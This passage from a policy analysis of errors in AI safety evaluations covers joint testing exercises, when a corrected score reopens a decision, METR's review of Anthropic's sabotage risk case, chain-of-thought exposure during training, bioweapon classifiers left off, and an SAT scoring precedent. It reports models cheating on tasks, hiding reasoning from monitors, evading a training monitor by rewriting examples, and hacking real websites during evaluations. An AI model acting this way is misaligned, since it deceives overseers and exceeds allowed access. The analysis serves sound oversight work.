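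Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two other models judged the results. The participants divided up the languages and had people label the attempts. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's labels for English.

The UK led the work on cybersecurity. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two further models, E and F, on the Cybench and Intercode tests. They started from a common baseline and then varied different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis.

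The exercise revealed several differences in method:

- People and the judge models often disagreed about whether an agent had behaved safely. One judge differed from the human labels in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.
- Some people forced every attempt into a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked it as impossible to assess.
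- France tried a different prompt for the judge. The original asked what kind of risk each task posed, which the testers already knew.
- South Korea found that randomness settings made no significant difference to one agent's safety. In the cybersecurity tests, higher randomness clearly lowered Model E's success rate.

The participants also found faults in Intercode. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Many of those tasks were still solvable, so the search does not show how many attempts would otherwise have succeeded. But if the problems did cause failures, they probably lowered Model F's score more than Model E's.

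The partners also had software in common with CAISI, since they used its implementation of Cybench. CAISI found that agents had discovered a solution accidentally left in one of its Cybench configuration files. The partners should check whether their copy had the same problem.

Seah and colleagues recommend examining tasks and transcripts and considering whether to leave out tasks that agents repeatedly fail because of such faults. Their main text sets no rule for who decides this or how the participants would correct a joint result after publication.

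The detailed results show that Model E got worse at higher randomness settings while Model F hardly changed, but the summary of key findings reverses the two models. Anyone can establish this error by comparing the two passages. The lead institute could correct it with a dated note and would not need nine approvals.

Another discrepancy is harder to resolve. Canada's chapter gives Model A a pass rate of 57.1% in English, and France's gives 60%. Both may be correct, because excluding eight of the 156 attempts as impossible to assess would raise the lower figure to the higher one. Canada and France could compare their calculations to find out. If they used different rules, the participants should publish both figures with the rule behind each until they agree on one.

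## When an error reopens a safety decision

Probably no safety decision depends on whether Model A passed 57.1% or 60% of its English attempts, so Canada and France can take their time resolving the difference. If a government had promised to allow the model in its hospitals only if it passed at least 60%, it would have to reconsider that decision.

An error is *material* to a decision if correcting it could change that decision. Materiality depends on the decision as well as the size of the error. A half-point error in a chemistry score can matter a lot to a developer whose model sits just under a safety threshold, even though a ten-point error would matter little to a customer who wants a translator. The evaluator that finds an error can't judge its materiality for every relying party, because it doesn't know what each of them decided or why.

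We say "could" because nobody knows whether a decision will change until someone has reconsidered it. Reopening a decision means going through the reasons again with the corrected evidence, and the outcome may well be the same.

### What should trigger a review

The strictest rule, reopening a decision after any error, would keep developers from dismissing embarrassing mistakes as trivial, but it would leave reviewers little time for anything else. Mistakes are common, and many are as minor as the wrong model names in Anthropic's system card. The rule would also give staff a reason to keep quiet about small mistakes.

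A narrower rule reopens the decision only if the corrected number falls on the other side of a threshold. The parties can agree on this rule in advance, and anyone can check it. But it doesn't cover errors that leave the number unchanged, and thresholds can move. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but would like them to honour it even then.

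The remaining option is to reopen a decision when the argument for it loses support, whether or not a number crosses a line. This catches the most, but someone has to judge how much support is gone. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) uses a scale that would serve the purpose:

| METR's label | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| Minor issue | Very unlikely to change the main conclusion |
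| Significant issue | Adds real uncertainty about a claim, but leaves the main conclusion standing |
| Critical issue | Likely to affect the main conclusion |

It seems best to combine the rules. The developer should log every error publicly, and crossing a threshold should automatically reopen the decision. When an error is a significant issue, the developer should have to write down which claims depended on the faulty evidence and why the conclusion still holds. This asks little of the developer and gives outsiders reasoning they can challenge.

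A conclusion may still be right when the evidence given for it is inadequate. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Much of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought showed little because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation had since supported it. Anyone who had relied on Anthropic's report needed to know about this better evidence, even though the conclusion was right.

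### A 20% correction near a threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer and two governments accept an estimate that a model's 50% time horizon is 14.5 hours. They have agreed that any model at 12 hours or more gets extra monitoring. The evaluator then finds a mistake like the one METR made with its regularisation term. The estimate falls by 20%, to 11.6 hours, so the extra monitoring can stop under the agreed rule.

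But suppose the 95% interval extends a factor of two in each direction, as METR's often do. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, and the interval can be read as a statement about where the true horizon lies, then the chance that it exceeds 12 hours is

p = Φ(ln(estimate / 12) / s), with s = ln 2 / 1.96 ≈ 0.354,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| | Before the correction | After it |
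|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 14.5 hours | 11.6 hours |
| 95% interval | 7.3 to 29 hours | 5.8 to 23.2 hours |
| Chance that the true horizon exceeds 12 hours | 70% | 46% |

Before the correction, the model was probably above the 12-hour threshold. Now the odds are close to even. Whether monitoring should end depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, C the cost of monitoring, and L the loss if the model is above the threshold and nobody monitors it. If monitoring would prevent that loss, it is worth having when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

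| Loss compared with the cost of monitoring | Monitor if the chance exceeds | At 70% | At 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 80% | No | No |
| 2 times | 50% | Yes | No |
| 10 times | 10% | Yes | Yes |

The error is material only in the middle row. Comparing the central estimate with 12 hours amounts to acting at a probability of 50%, which is right only if a missed danger is twice as bad as unnecessary monitoring. That ratio seems far too low for a serious danger. If a missed danger is ten times as bad, the parties should keep monitoring until the estimate falls to about 7.6 hours.

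The developer can fairly reply that the parties agreed on a central estimate, and that the threshold was never a real commitment if the governments may bring up the interval whenever the estimate favors the developer. The parties should settle beforehand how the interval affects the decision, for instance by requiring monitoring whenever the chance of exceeding 12 hours is above 10%. Without such a rule, the governments should keep the monitoring in place while they reconsider, because a 20% correction inside an interval this wide is weak evidence that the model is safe.

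### Which direction of error is dangerous

The 10-to-1 ratio reflects that errors in one direction are more dangerous than errors in the other. If a test measures a dangerous capability, the more dangerous error is a score that is too low, because the developer may release the model with too little protection. If it measures a safeguard, a score that is too high is more dangerous.

| What the test measures | Score too low | Score too high |
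|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Too little protection | Unneeded protection, delay and cost |
| Safeguard | Unneeded repairs, delay and cost | Reliance on protection that isn't there |

A grader that rejects correct answers understates a model's ability. In a test of skill at making weapons, this could lead people to release a model they should have restricted, whereas in a general mathematics test it is a nuisance. The faults in FrontierMath and CritPt mostly lowered scores, so similar faults in a weapons test would be hazardous.

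Small errors in safeguard scores can matter more than they appear to. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful attempts and a faulty test reports 95%, the error is five points, but twice as many attempts get through as the developer expects. Scores also depend on the test conditions. Anthropic tested a key part of the monitoring it uses during training on realistic examples of models exploiting flaws in their tasks, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe problem. When Claude Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and had up to ten rounds to rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught, about 40% fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hostile because it does not train models against the monitor. A relying party who quoted the 90% without its conditions would overstate the safeguard, even though both measurements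 were sound.

An error that overstates a model's risk can still reduce trust in the developer's other experiments. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena runs on Claude Opus 4.6 had methodological faults and that the model was probably less stealthy than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

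The asymmetry also suggests different standards of proof. A correction that calls for more protection can take effect at once, but one that permits less should wait until a party with nothing to gain has confirmed it. However, if evaluators look only for faults that make dangerous models appear safe, their corrected scores will drift upwards, and people will eventually stop believing them. Evaluators should therefore publish their best estimate and build any caution into the decision rule.

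### When no single correction settles the score

Sometimes the parties agree about what went wrong but have no agreed way to correct it. The main example is cheating by models. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated and five in which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had, though the infrastructure and the checks for cheating differed between the two models. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

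Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a dangerous task. It honestly succeeds in 50, honestly fails in 40 and cheats in 10. There are at least three ways to score it:

| Treatment of the 10 cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% |
| Leave them out | 55.6% |
| Count them as successes | 60% |

Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures gives the share of all attempts in which it demonstrated the skill. This figure can be too low, because a model that cheats may also be able to do the task. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. If cheating had been impossible and the other 90 attempts had gone the same way, the success rate would have been from 50% to 60%.

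If the threshold is 45% or 65%, the choice of figure doesn't affect the decision. At 55% it does, and recalculating from the existing verdicts can't settle which figure is right. The evaluator has to close the loophole and run those attempts again. In the meantime, a party deciding about a dangerous capability should use 60%, because a figure that is too low is the dangerous error, while a customer choosing a reliable assistant would sensibly use 50%. Both can rely on the same evaluation if the evaluator reports all three numbers.

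### METR's agreement with Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6

The closest the AI field has come to a jointly accepted safety result is probably Anthropic's verdict on the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in early 2026. Sabotage here means actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined eight ways this could happen, such as the model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control.

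Anthropic gave METR a complete draft on 11 February, answered more than two dozen questions, and sent a revised version on 3 March. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in response to the revisions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found some parts of the argument more convincing than others.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | METR's verdict |
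|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |
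| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |

METR mainly worried that the model might recognise a test and behave better in it. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR's agreement was informative because METR saw non-public evidence and made real criticisms, but it was not fully independent. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, and METR depended on the company for most facts about training. If Anthropic was mistaken about its training process, METR would probably repeat the mistake.

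### The exposed chains of thought

Anthropic had in fact been mistaken about its training. On 7 April it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the newer Claude Mythos Preview. In it, the company disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A reward is the score a model receives during training for how well it did.

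The error affected about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. These episodes covered office tasks, operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for those models, so applying the 8% to the model that METR reviewed would be wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
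|---|---|
| 11 February | METR receives the first draft on Opus 4.6 |
| 3 March | METR receives the revised draft |
| 12 March | METR publishes its reviews of both |
| 7 April | Anthropic discloses the exposure |
| 8 May | METR publishes its review on automated research |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes a new Risk Report |

Exposure matters because a model that loses reward for writing that it plans to cheat may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and still cheat. A clean chain of thought is then weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a model that intends to cheat admits it in its reasoning 80% of the time, and an honest model never writes such an admission. A clean chain of thought is then five times as likely from an honest model as from a cheating one (1 ÷ 0.2). If training lowers the admission rate to 50%, it is only twice as likely. An admission is as strong evidence of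 cheating as before, so the exposure weakens only conclusions based on the absence of one.

For Opus 4.6, those conclusions mainly supported the two claims with which METR had significant issues, about hiding goals and about limits on hidden reasoning. The exposure is also relevant to a section of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk", which concerns the risk that training has made an evaluation look better than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Rewarding a model on its reasoning text can create this risk.

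Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, but nobody knows by how much. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did no worse, so it was probably not hiding useful information in the wording. METR had already objected, in its review of Opus 4.6, that mathematics is a poor guide here, because a model has more to gain from hiding a decision to cheat than from hiding algebra. On SHADE-Arena, the rate of undetected success in runs with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error may have contributed to this rise, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable, and the earlier Opus 4.6 had the same error.

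Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats the exposure mostly as a failure of process. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, under 0.01%, near the end of training, and Anthropic had reported it in the model's system card. Redwood thinks this should have led to checks, and that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, because if 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 misses all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. A sample of that size would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the earlier error.

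In comments on a forum copy of the article, one reader argued that the exposure was harmless because the reward in these areas depends on whether the model completed the task. Others replied that a model acting as judge might well penalise a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic reported that preference models, which score answers by how good they seem, sometimes saw the reasoning, which supports the second view. According to figures another commenter quoted for two later models, the exposure affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, but the two did not differ significantly in stealth on SHADE-Arena. This is mild evidence that the effect is small, though the models may differ in other ways.

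### Whether either party revised its conclusion

Neither party appears to have revised its verdict on Opus 4.6 because of the exposure. In April, Anthropic still held that Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide dangerous goals. It rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded that its own errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, though the same standard of rigour would not be enough for stronger models.

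METR (2026) promised when it published its reviews to issue an update if Anthropic's public report changed in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. That promise covers changes to the document, but doesn't clearly cover a new fact about training that comes out in a report on a different model. METR's May review again agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6, but on a different question, automated research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that they could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but not make them highly robust. Its executive summary doesn't mention the exposure either.

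Leaving the verdict unchanged was probably right. Redwood, a critic, accepts that Anthropic's risk argument relied little on reading chains of thought. METR's agreement also drew on weeks of public use, and the exposure doesn't affect Anthropic's security measures. On METR's scale, the issue looks significant but not critical. That is an outsider's guess, though, and the parties could have made it unnecessary by publishing a short joint note that named the affected claims and confirmed the verdict. METR was already uncertain about one of those claims, so the argument had a smaller margin of support than the word "agree" suggests.

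A reviewer can avoid this gap by promising to revisit its conclusion if the developer reports, in any document, an error that affects evidence the review used. The developer would have to tell the reviewer directly, because only the developer knows which models an error in its training code has affected.

### Anthropic's two revisions of August 2026

Anthropic changed two ratings from "very low" to "low" in the Risk Report it published on 14 August, each for a different reason.

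| | Misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Period the change concerns | Up to July 2026 | February 2026, in hindsight |
| Reason | More uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations | Safeguards had been off on some platforms |
| What was wrong | Perhaps nothing in the argument itself | The assessment had left out a source of risk |

The misalignment rating concerns harm that models might cause by acting against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but the company raised the rating anyway because of what had emerged about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. thezvi agrees with the higher rating and gives a stronger reason for it. Anthropic's case partly assumes that the company would notice if its models misbehaved.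 Yet in one evaluation its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. If thezvi is right, the incidents were evidence against a premise of Anthropic's case as well as a source of general uncertainty.

Anthropic changed the conclusion after losing confidence in an argument, although no score had crossed a threshold. A rule based on lost support would require the same change. The decision was disputed within the company, according to a review of the draft that Anthropic had one of its own models write.

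The correction of the February verdict has a simpler cause. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February appeared while the classifiers were off, and the company now admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) places the retroactive change in the category of non-novel weapons, which covers known chemical and biological agents.

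This was an omission in the risk assessment, not a faulty benchmark. Re-grading could not have found it, because every evaluation of the classifiers could have been accurate for the traffic they ran on. A party that checked only the scores would have accepted the February verdict. METR reviewed only the February report's section on automated research, so its agreement did not cover biological weapons.

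Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts and found no clear misuse. The search could have missed cases, but if its results are roughly right, the gap did little or no harm.

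Correcting the verdict was still justified. A risk rating describes what could have happened given the protection in place, and in February the protection was weaker than Anthropic believed. The company also concluded that the discovery makes similar undiscovered problems more likely. Anyone who relied on its other February ratings has some reason to trust them a little less.

### The duty to update under the EU Code of Practice

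Anthropic could choose how and when to announce these changes. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, limits that choice for developers that sign it. They must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, a Model Report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined".

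This rule is based on lost support and sets no numerical threshold. Examples of grounds include changes to the model or its use, serious incidents and near misses, as well as developments that undermine the external validity of evaluations, substantially improve evaluation methods, or suggest for other reasons that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. External validity means that a result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A grader that rejects correct answers is a fault within the test, so it fits better under the last ground, as does the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

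The duty also depends on the direction of the error. A correction showing that a dangerous capability is greater than the developer thought may undermine the case for accepting the risk. A correction that lowers the estimate, such as from 14.5 to 11.6 hours, normally leaves that case intact and so does not require an immediate update. It would usually appear in the next regular update, since signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

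The deadlines are loose. A developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to make an update after it learns of the grounds for one, and must give the AI Office the new report within five business days of the update being confirmed. An update is confirmed once it has received the approvals required by the developer's own procedures, so the five days start only when the company has finished deliberating. In some cases, the developer can take up to 15 business days if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report first. For an error found in a safety evaluation, a separate deadline for a first warning would be more useful than a short deadline for the finished document.

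The updated report must include the results of a full new risk assessment and a changelog with the date, a version number, and how and why the report changed. Relying parties outside the AI Office may see less, because developers publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The measure requires a developer to redo its argument, but whether a certificate based on the old argument stays valid is a separate legal question.

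## Who bears the cost and what users of the result are owed

When a developer has to redo its risk assessment under the Code of Practice, it presumably pays for the work, even if the fault was in someone else's test. It could try to recover the money from the test's maker, but the two rarely have an agreement about errors. A customer who bought the wrong model is in the same position.

A shared error creates work for the people who find it, repair the test and, if a re-grade isn't enough, run the models again. It also causes losses through decisions that people make while the wrong result is in use.

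The work is fairly easy to measure but harder to predict. OpenAI's audits of two coding tests took at least 828 and 1,430 reviews of individual tasks by engineers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites Epoch's original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty, or about 25 out of 350. Epoch eventually corrected or removed 147, so a budget based on the estimate would have covered about a sixth of them.

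Losses from past decisions are difficult to measure. A customer who bought model B because of an error in model A's score has lost only the difference in value between the two, which may be small. The sale that A's developer lost went to B's developer. If everyone who lost something could claim it from the evaluator, the claims would exceed the net loss to society because they would ignore what B's developer gained.

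### Who should pay

There are four obvious rules for sharing these costs, and each affects how hard people look for errors and how willing they are to admit them.

| Rule | Effect on looking for errors | Effect on disclosing them |
|---|---|---|
| The party at fault pays | Encourages checks before publication, discourages them afterwards | Discourages the party at fault |
| The party best placed to prevent the error pays | Encourages checks where they are cheapest | Discourages that party, encourages everyone else |
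| All users share the cost | Pays for audits that no single user would buy | Makes an admission cheaper for everyone |
| Losses stay where they fall | Encourages users to check, but not the evaluator | Makes an admission cheap for the evaluator |

Making the party at fault pay seems fair, but an evaluator that has already published a result may then prefer not to look at it again. Let q be the chance that the test contains a serious error that a search would find, c the cost of the search, and L the evaluator's bill if an outsider exposes the error. Let r be the chance that an outsider does so, and d the share of L that the evaluator pays if it finds and discloses the error itself. Its expected costs are

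without a search: q·r·L

with a search: c + q·d·L

so a search is cheaper for the evaluator when d < r − c/(qL).

Suppose that q is 20%, r is 50%, a search costs $20,000 and the full bill is $1 million. Not searching costs the evaluator $100,000 on average. If it must pay the full bill for errors it discloses, searching costs $220,000 on average, so it won't search. If it pays only a quarter of the bill for those errors, searching costs $70,000 and becomes the better choice, but users then recover only a quarter of their losses when the evaluator discloses an error.

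The discount also depends on how likely outsiders are to expose the error. If that chance is only one in ten, not searching costs the evaluator $20,000, and even forgiving the whole bill would only let it break even. When an evaluator keeps its tasks private, outsiders are unlikely to expose an error, so users should insist on regular independent audits of the test.

Sometimes the party at fault isn't the one best placed to prevent the error. Chen's harness caused his wrong labels by reading the τ-bench database a second time, so under a rule based on fault he would pay for at least part of the damage. Under a rule based on prevention, τ-bench's maintainers would pay, because they could make the reset safe once for everybody, whereas each harness builder would have to discover the problem separately. But people who give a test away may withdraw it if they have to pay for how others use it.

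Sharing the cost of finding errors among users works well. If an audit costs $30,000 and is worth $2,000 to each of 50 users, it is worth $100,000 to them together, but none would pay for it alone. Sharing past losses works less well, because when an evaluator is careless, its users would pay for the resulting errors.

Not compensating people for their losses is harsh on those who had no way to detect the error, but it makes errors easier for evaluators to admit. HAL's maintainers confirmed three errors and posted notices about five weeks after learning of them. A university group that expected claims for damages would probably have consulted a lawyer first, and its notices might have been later and vaguer.

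It therefore seems best to treat the costs separately. Users should share the cost of finding errors, perhaps through a fee on every score that a developer submits. The test's owner decides how carefully to write the test, so it should pay for repairs. It should also pay to rerun the models that people still compare. Those who suffered past losses should usually bear them if the evaluator published the result for free and disclosed the error promptly. An evaluator that sold the result, or knew about the error and kept quiet, should pay for those losses.

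### Who has paid so far

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and later commissioned harder ones. Epoch may test any model on the 300 problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about it.

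In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch set out what OpenAI could see before the revision of June 2026:

| Private problems | Total | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI therefore had 78% of the private solutions, and its competitors had none. Apart from Epoch, OpenAI was best placed to notice an error in the answer key. A competitor whose model lost points because of such an error could not check the key, and Epoch needed OpenAI's consent to show it to them.

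There is no clear sign that this access raised the scores of OpenAI's own models. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. According to Epoch, neither difference is statistically significant.

On its page for the corrected version, Epoch AI says OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development but doesn't say who paid for the corrections. Epoch chose which models to rerun. In posts that backlist reproduces, it said that the first new scores included recent Claude Opus models and that Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models would follow. A developer whose model Epoch leaves out keeps a score that is probably too low, and without access to the private problems, it can't pay for its own rerun.

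Developers have also paid for audits of tests they don't own, as OpenAI did with the two coding tests, and everyone else got the findings free. Universities have paid for some of the searching too. Stanford Report's *Researchers work to squash 'fantastic bugs' hidden in AI benchmarks* describes a method, partly funded by a Stanford institute, that looks for questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains why each question might be faulty, and people review the ones it flags. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws. The method makes errors much easier to find but doesn't repair them. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, says benchmark makers mostly accept the need for better measurement but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

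Other outsiders seem to have worked without pay. HAL's maintainers apparently did not pay for Liu's audit, and a volunteer wrote the unadopted fix for τ²-bench. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises research showing that people who probe AI models can also lose access or face legal threats. This has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith evaluators. Analysing a public log carries less risk than probing a company's model, so leaderboards that publish their logs will probably get more free help.

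### Contracts and insurance

No publicly known contract, liability term or insurance policy appears to specifically cover losses from a faulty AI evaluation, though private contracts may. It is unclear whether a paid evaluator's ordinary professional liability policy would cover a careless grading error.

Contracts do shift other AI risks. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that some AI vendors have offered customers unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. They expect AI to affect several existing kinds of insurance, including professional liability, but warn that components shared across industries make the total risk hard to assess.

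A shared evaluation creates the same difficulty. If an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through a faulty evaluation, it expects to pay an average of $1 million a year.

| | Separate errors | One error that affects all 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $1 million | $1 million |
| Standard deviation | about $1 million | about $10 million |
| Chance that all 100 firms claim in the same year | practically zero | 1% |

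Insuring more firms makes the insurer's costs more predictable if the firms' errors are independent, but only increases the largest possible bill if they all rely on one grader. An insurer might therefore charge more to firms that rely on a single test, which would give them a reason to get a second measurement. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of rare, very large losses to investors, could help with AI incidents that affect a whole society, though a faulty benchmark would seldom cause losses that large.

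### What laboratories owe their customers

Even without a contract, users of a faulty result can reasonably ask for prompt notice, the direction and size of the error, a corrected result, time to adjust, and protection if they relied on the old result in good faith. The direction of the error is often the most urgent. A hospital needs to know at once that a model is less safe than reported, even if the evaluator needs another month to work out by how much.

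ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, imposes some of these duties. A lecture by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reproduces clause 7.10 of the 2017 edition. The clause applies when a laboratory's work doesn't meet its own procedures or the requirements it agreed with a customer. The laboratory must assess how significant the problem is, including its impact on previous results, and decide whether the work is acceptable. Then, "where necessary, the customer is notified and work is recalled".

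The duty to check previous results is the most useful part for AI. PJLA (2021), which accredits laboratories, calls this check "reverse traceability". If a laboratory discovers that an instrument was out of tolerance, it must check whether this affected any statement of compliance it gave a customer, and record the investigation. An AI evaluator could do the same by listing every result a faulty grader produced, including results nobody had questioned.

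The clause would still leave many users of AI evaluations without notice. It sets no deadline and lets the laboratory judge when notice is necessary. It also protects the customer who ordered the work, but most people who rely on a leaderboard did not order the evaluation.

Educational testing has a longer tradition of common rules than AI evaluation. Three US associations have published joint standards since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The *QC Guidelines* make everyone involved in scoring responsible for anticipating, preventing and addressing errors, such as a wrong answer key. By contrast, surveys cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that AI auditors lack shared standards.

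### The October 2005 SAT

About 495,000 people took the SAT, a US college entrance exam, in October 2005. Some of their answer sheets were damp and had expanded, and scanners at Pearson, the company that scored the test, misread them. The College Board, which owns the exam, found out only after two or so of the students relying on these scores had paid to have their answers scored by hand. That service cost $50 in 2007, according to The Tech's *Two Testing Companies Agree to Pay to Settle SAT Error Lawsuit* (2007).

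The College Board announced the error in March 2006, in the middle of the admissions season. By its final count, 4,411 scores had been too low, a few by as much as 450 points out of 2,400. Honawar (2006), in *SAT Glitches Prompt Broader Testing Worries*, reported that about 83% of the corrected scores rose by 10 to 40 points and only 5% by 100 or more.

When Pearson rechecked the test, it missed 1,600 sheets, and it later turned out to have missed 27,000 more. Honawar (2006), in *A National Roundup*, reported that those 27,000 included another 375 scores that were too low. A first notice should therefore state which results the evaluator has rechecked, so that nobody assumes the rest are correct.

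The notice still helped some applicants. The College Board sent colleges the higher scores, and the students got their testing fees back, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Scanning problem leads to 4000 SAT scores lowered incorrectly* (2006). Rutgers University admitted seven more students and gave two others scholarships. Duquesne University reversed its rejection of one student and offered a scholarship, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2006) reported. Other students said their low scores had influenced where they applied, and by March it was too late to apply elsewhere.

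Another 613 students received scores that were 10 to 40 points too high. According to Inside Higher Ed, the College Board did not correct those scores and never told the students. It argued that students should not suffer for its mistake and that they no longer had time to retake the test. This protected students who had relied on their scores in good faith, but it disadvantaged applicants who competed with them for places and scholarships.

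Lawyers sued on behalf of those competitors too, which could have increased the number of claimants from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand. Education Week (2006) reported that the lawyers also planned to ask for everyone's fees back, because the SAT is partly scored on a curve and the misread sheets could have affected every score. That effect must have been tiny, since even if the scores that were too low had been off by 50 points on average, they would have changed the overall average by less than half a point.

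MPR News' *Proposed $3M settlement for wrong SAT scores* (2007) reports that the College Board and Pearson agreed in August 2007 to pay $2.85 million, subject to a court's approval. Every student whose score had been too low could claim $275 with a short form, and those who had suffered more could ask a retired judge for a larger amount. If every eligible student claimed the $275, those payments would total about $1.2 million. The offer excluded students with accurate scores, even though they may have lost places to students with inflated ones.

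With a fixed minimum, nobody needs to prove what a college would have done with the right score. It would suit an evaluator that sells test results to many small customers, most of whom could never prove a loss. The evaluator could refund the fee automatically and let customers with larger losses make a separate claim.

*SAT Score Error Cover-Up Continues*, by FairTest, a group that opposes heavy reliance on standardised tests, criticised how long the College Board took to notify people. It also objected that the investigator, Booz Allen Hamilton, had received more than $5 million from the College Board for other work in 2004–2005. The investigator's report did not try to explain how the sheets had become damp. The College Board did adopt a sensible new check, scanning every sheet twice on different days and different machines. A second scan on the same machine would have been more likely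 to repeat the same misreading.

### Breath tests in New Jersey

Pearson still had the answer sheets and could scan them again. When New Jersey discovered a problem with its breath tests for drunk drivers, it could not redo them, because nobody can measure the same breath twice.

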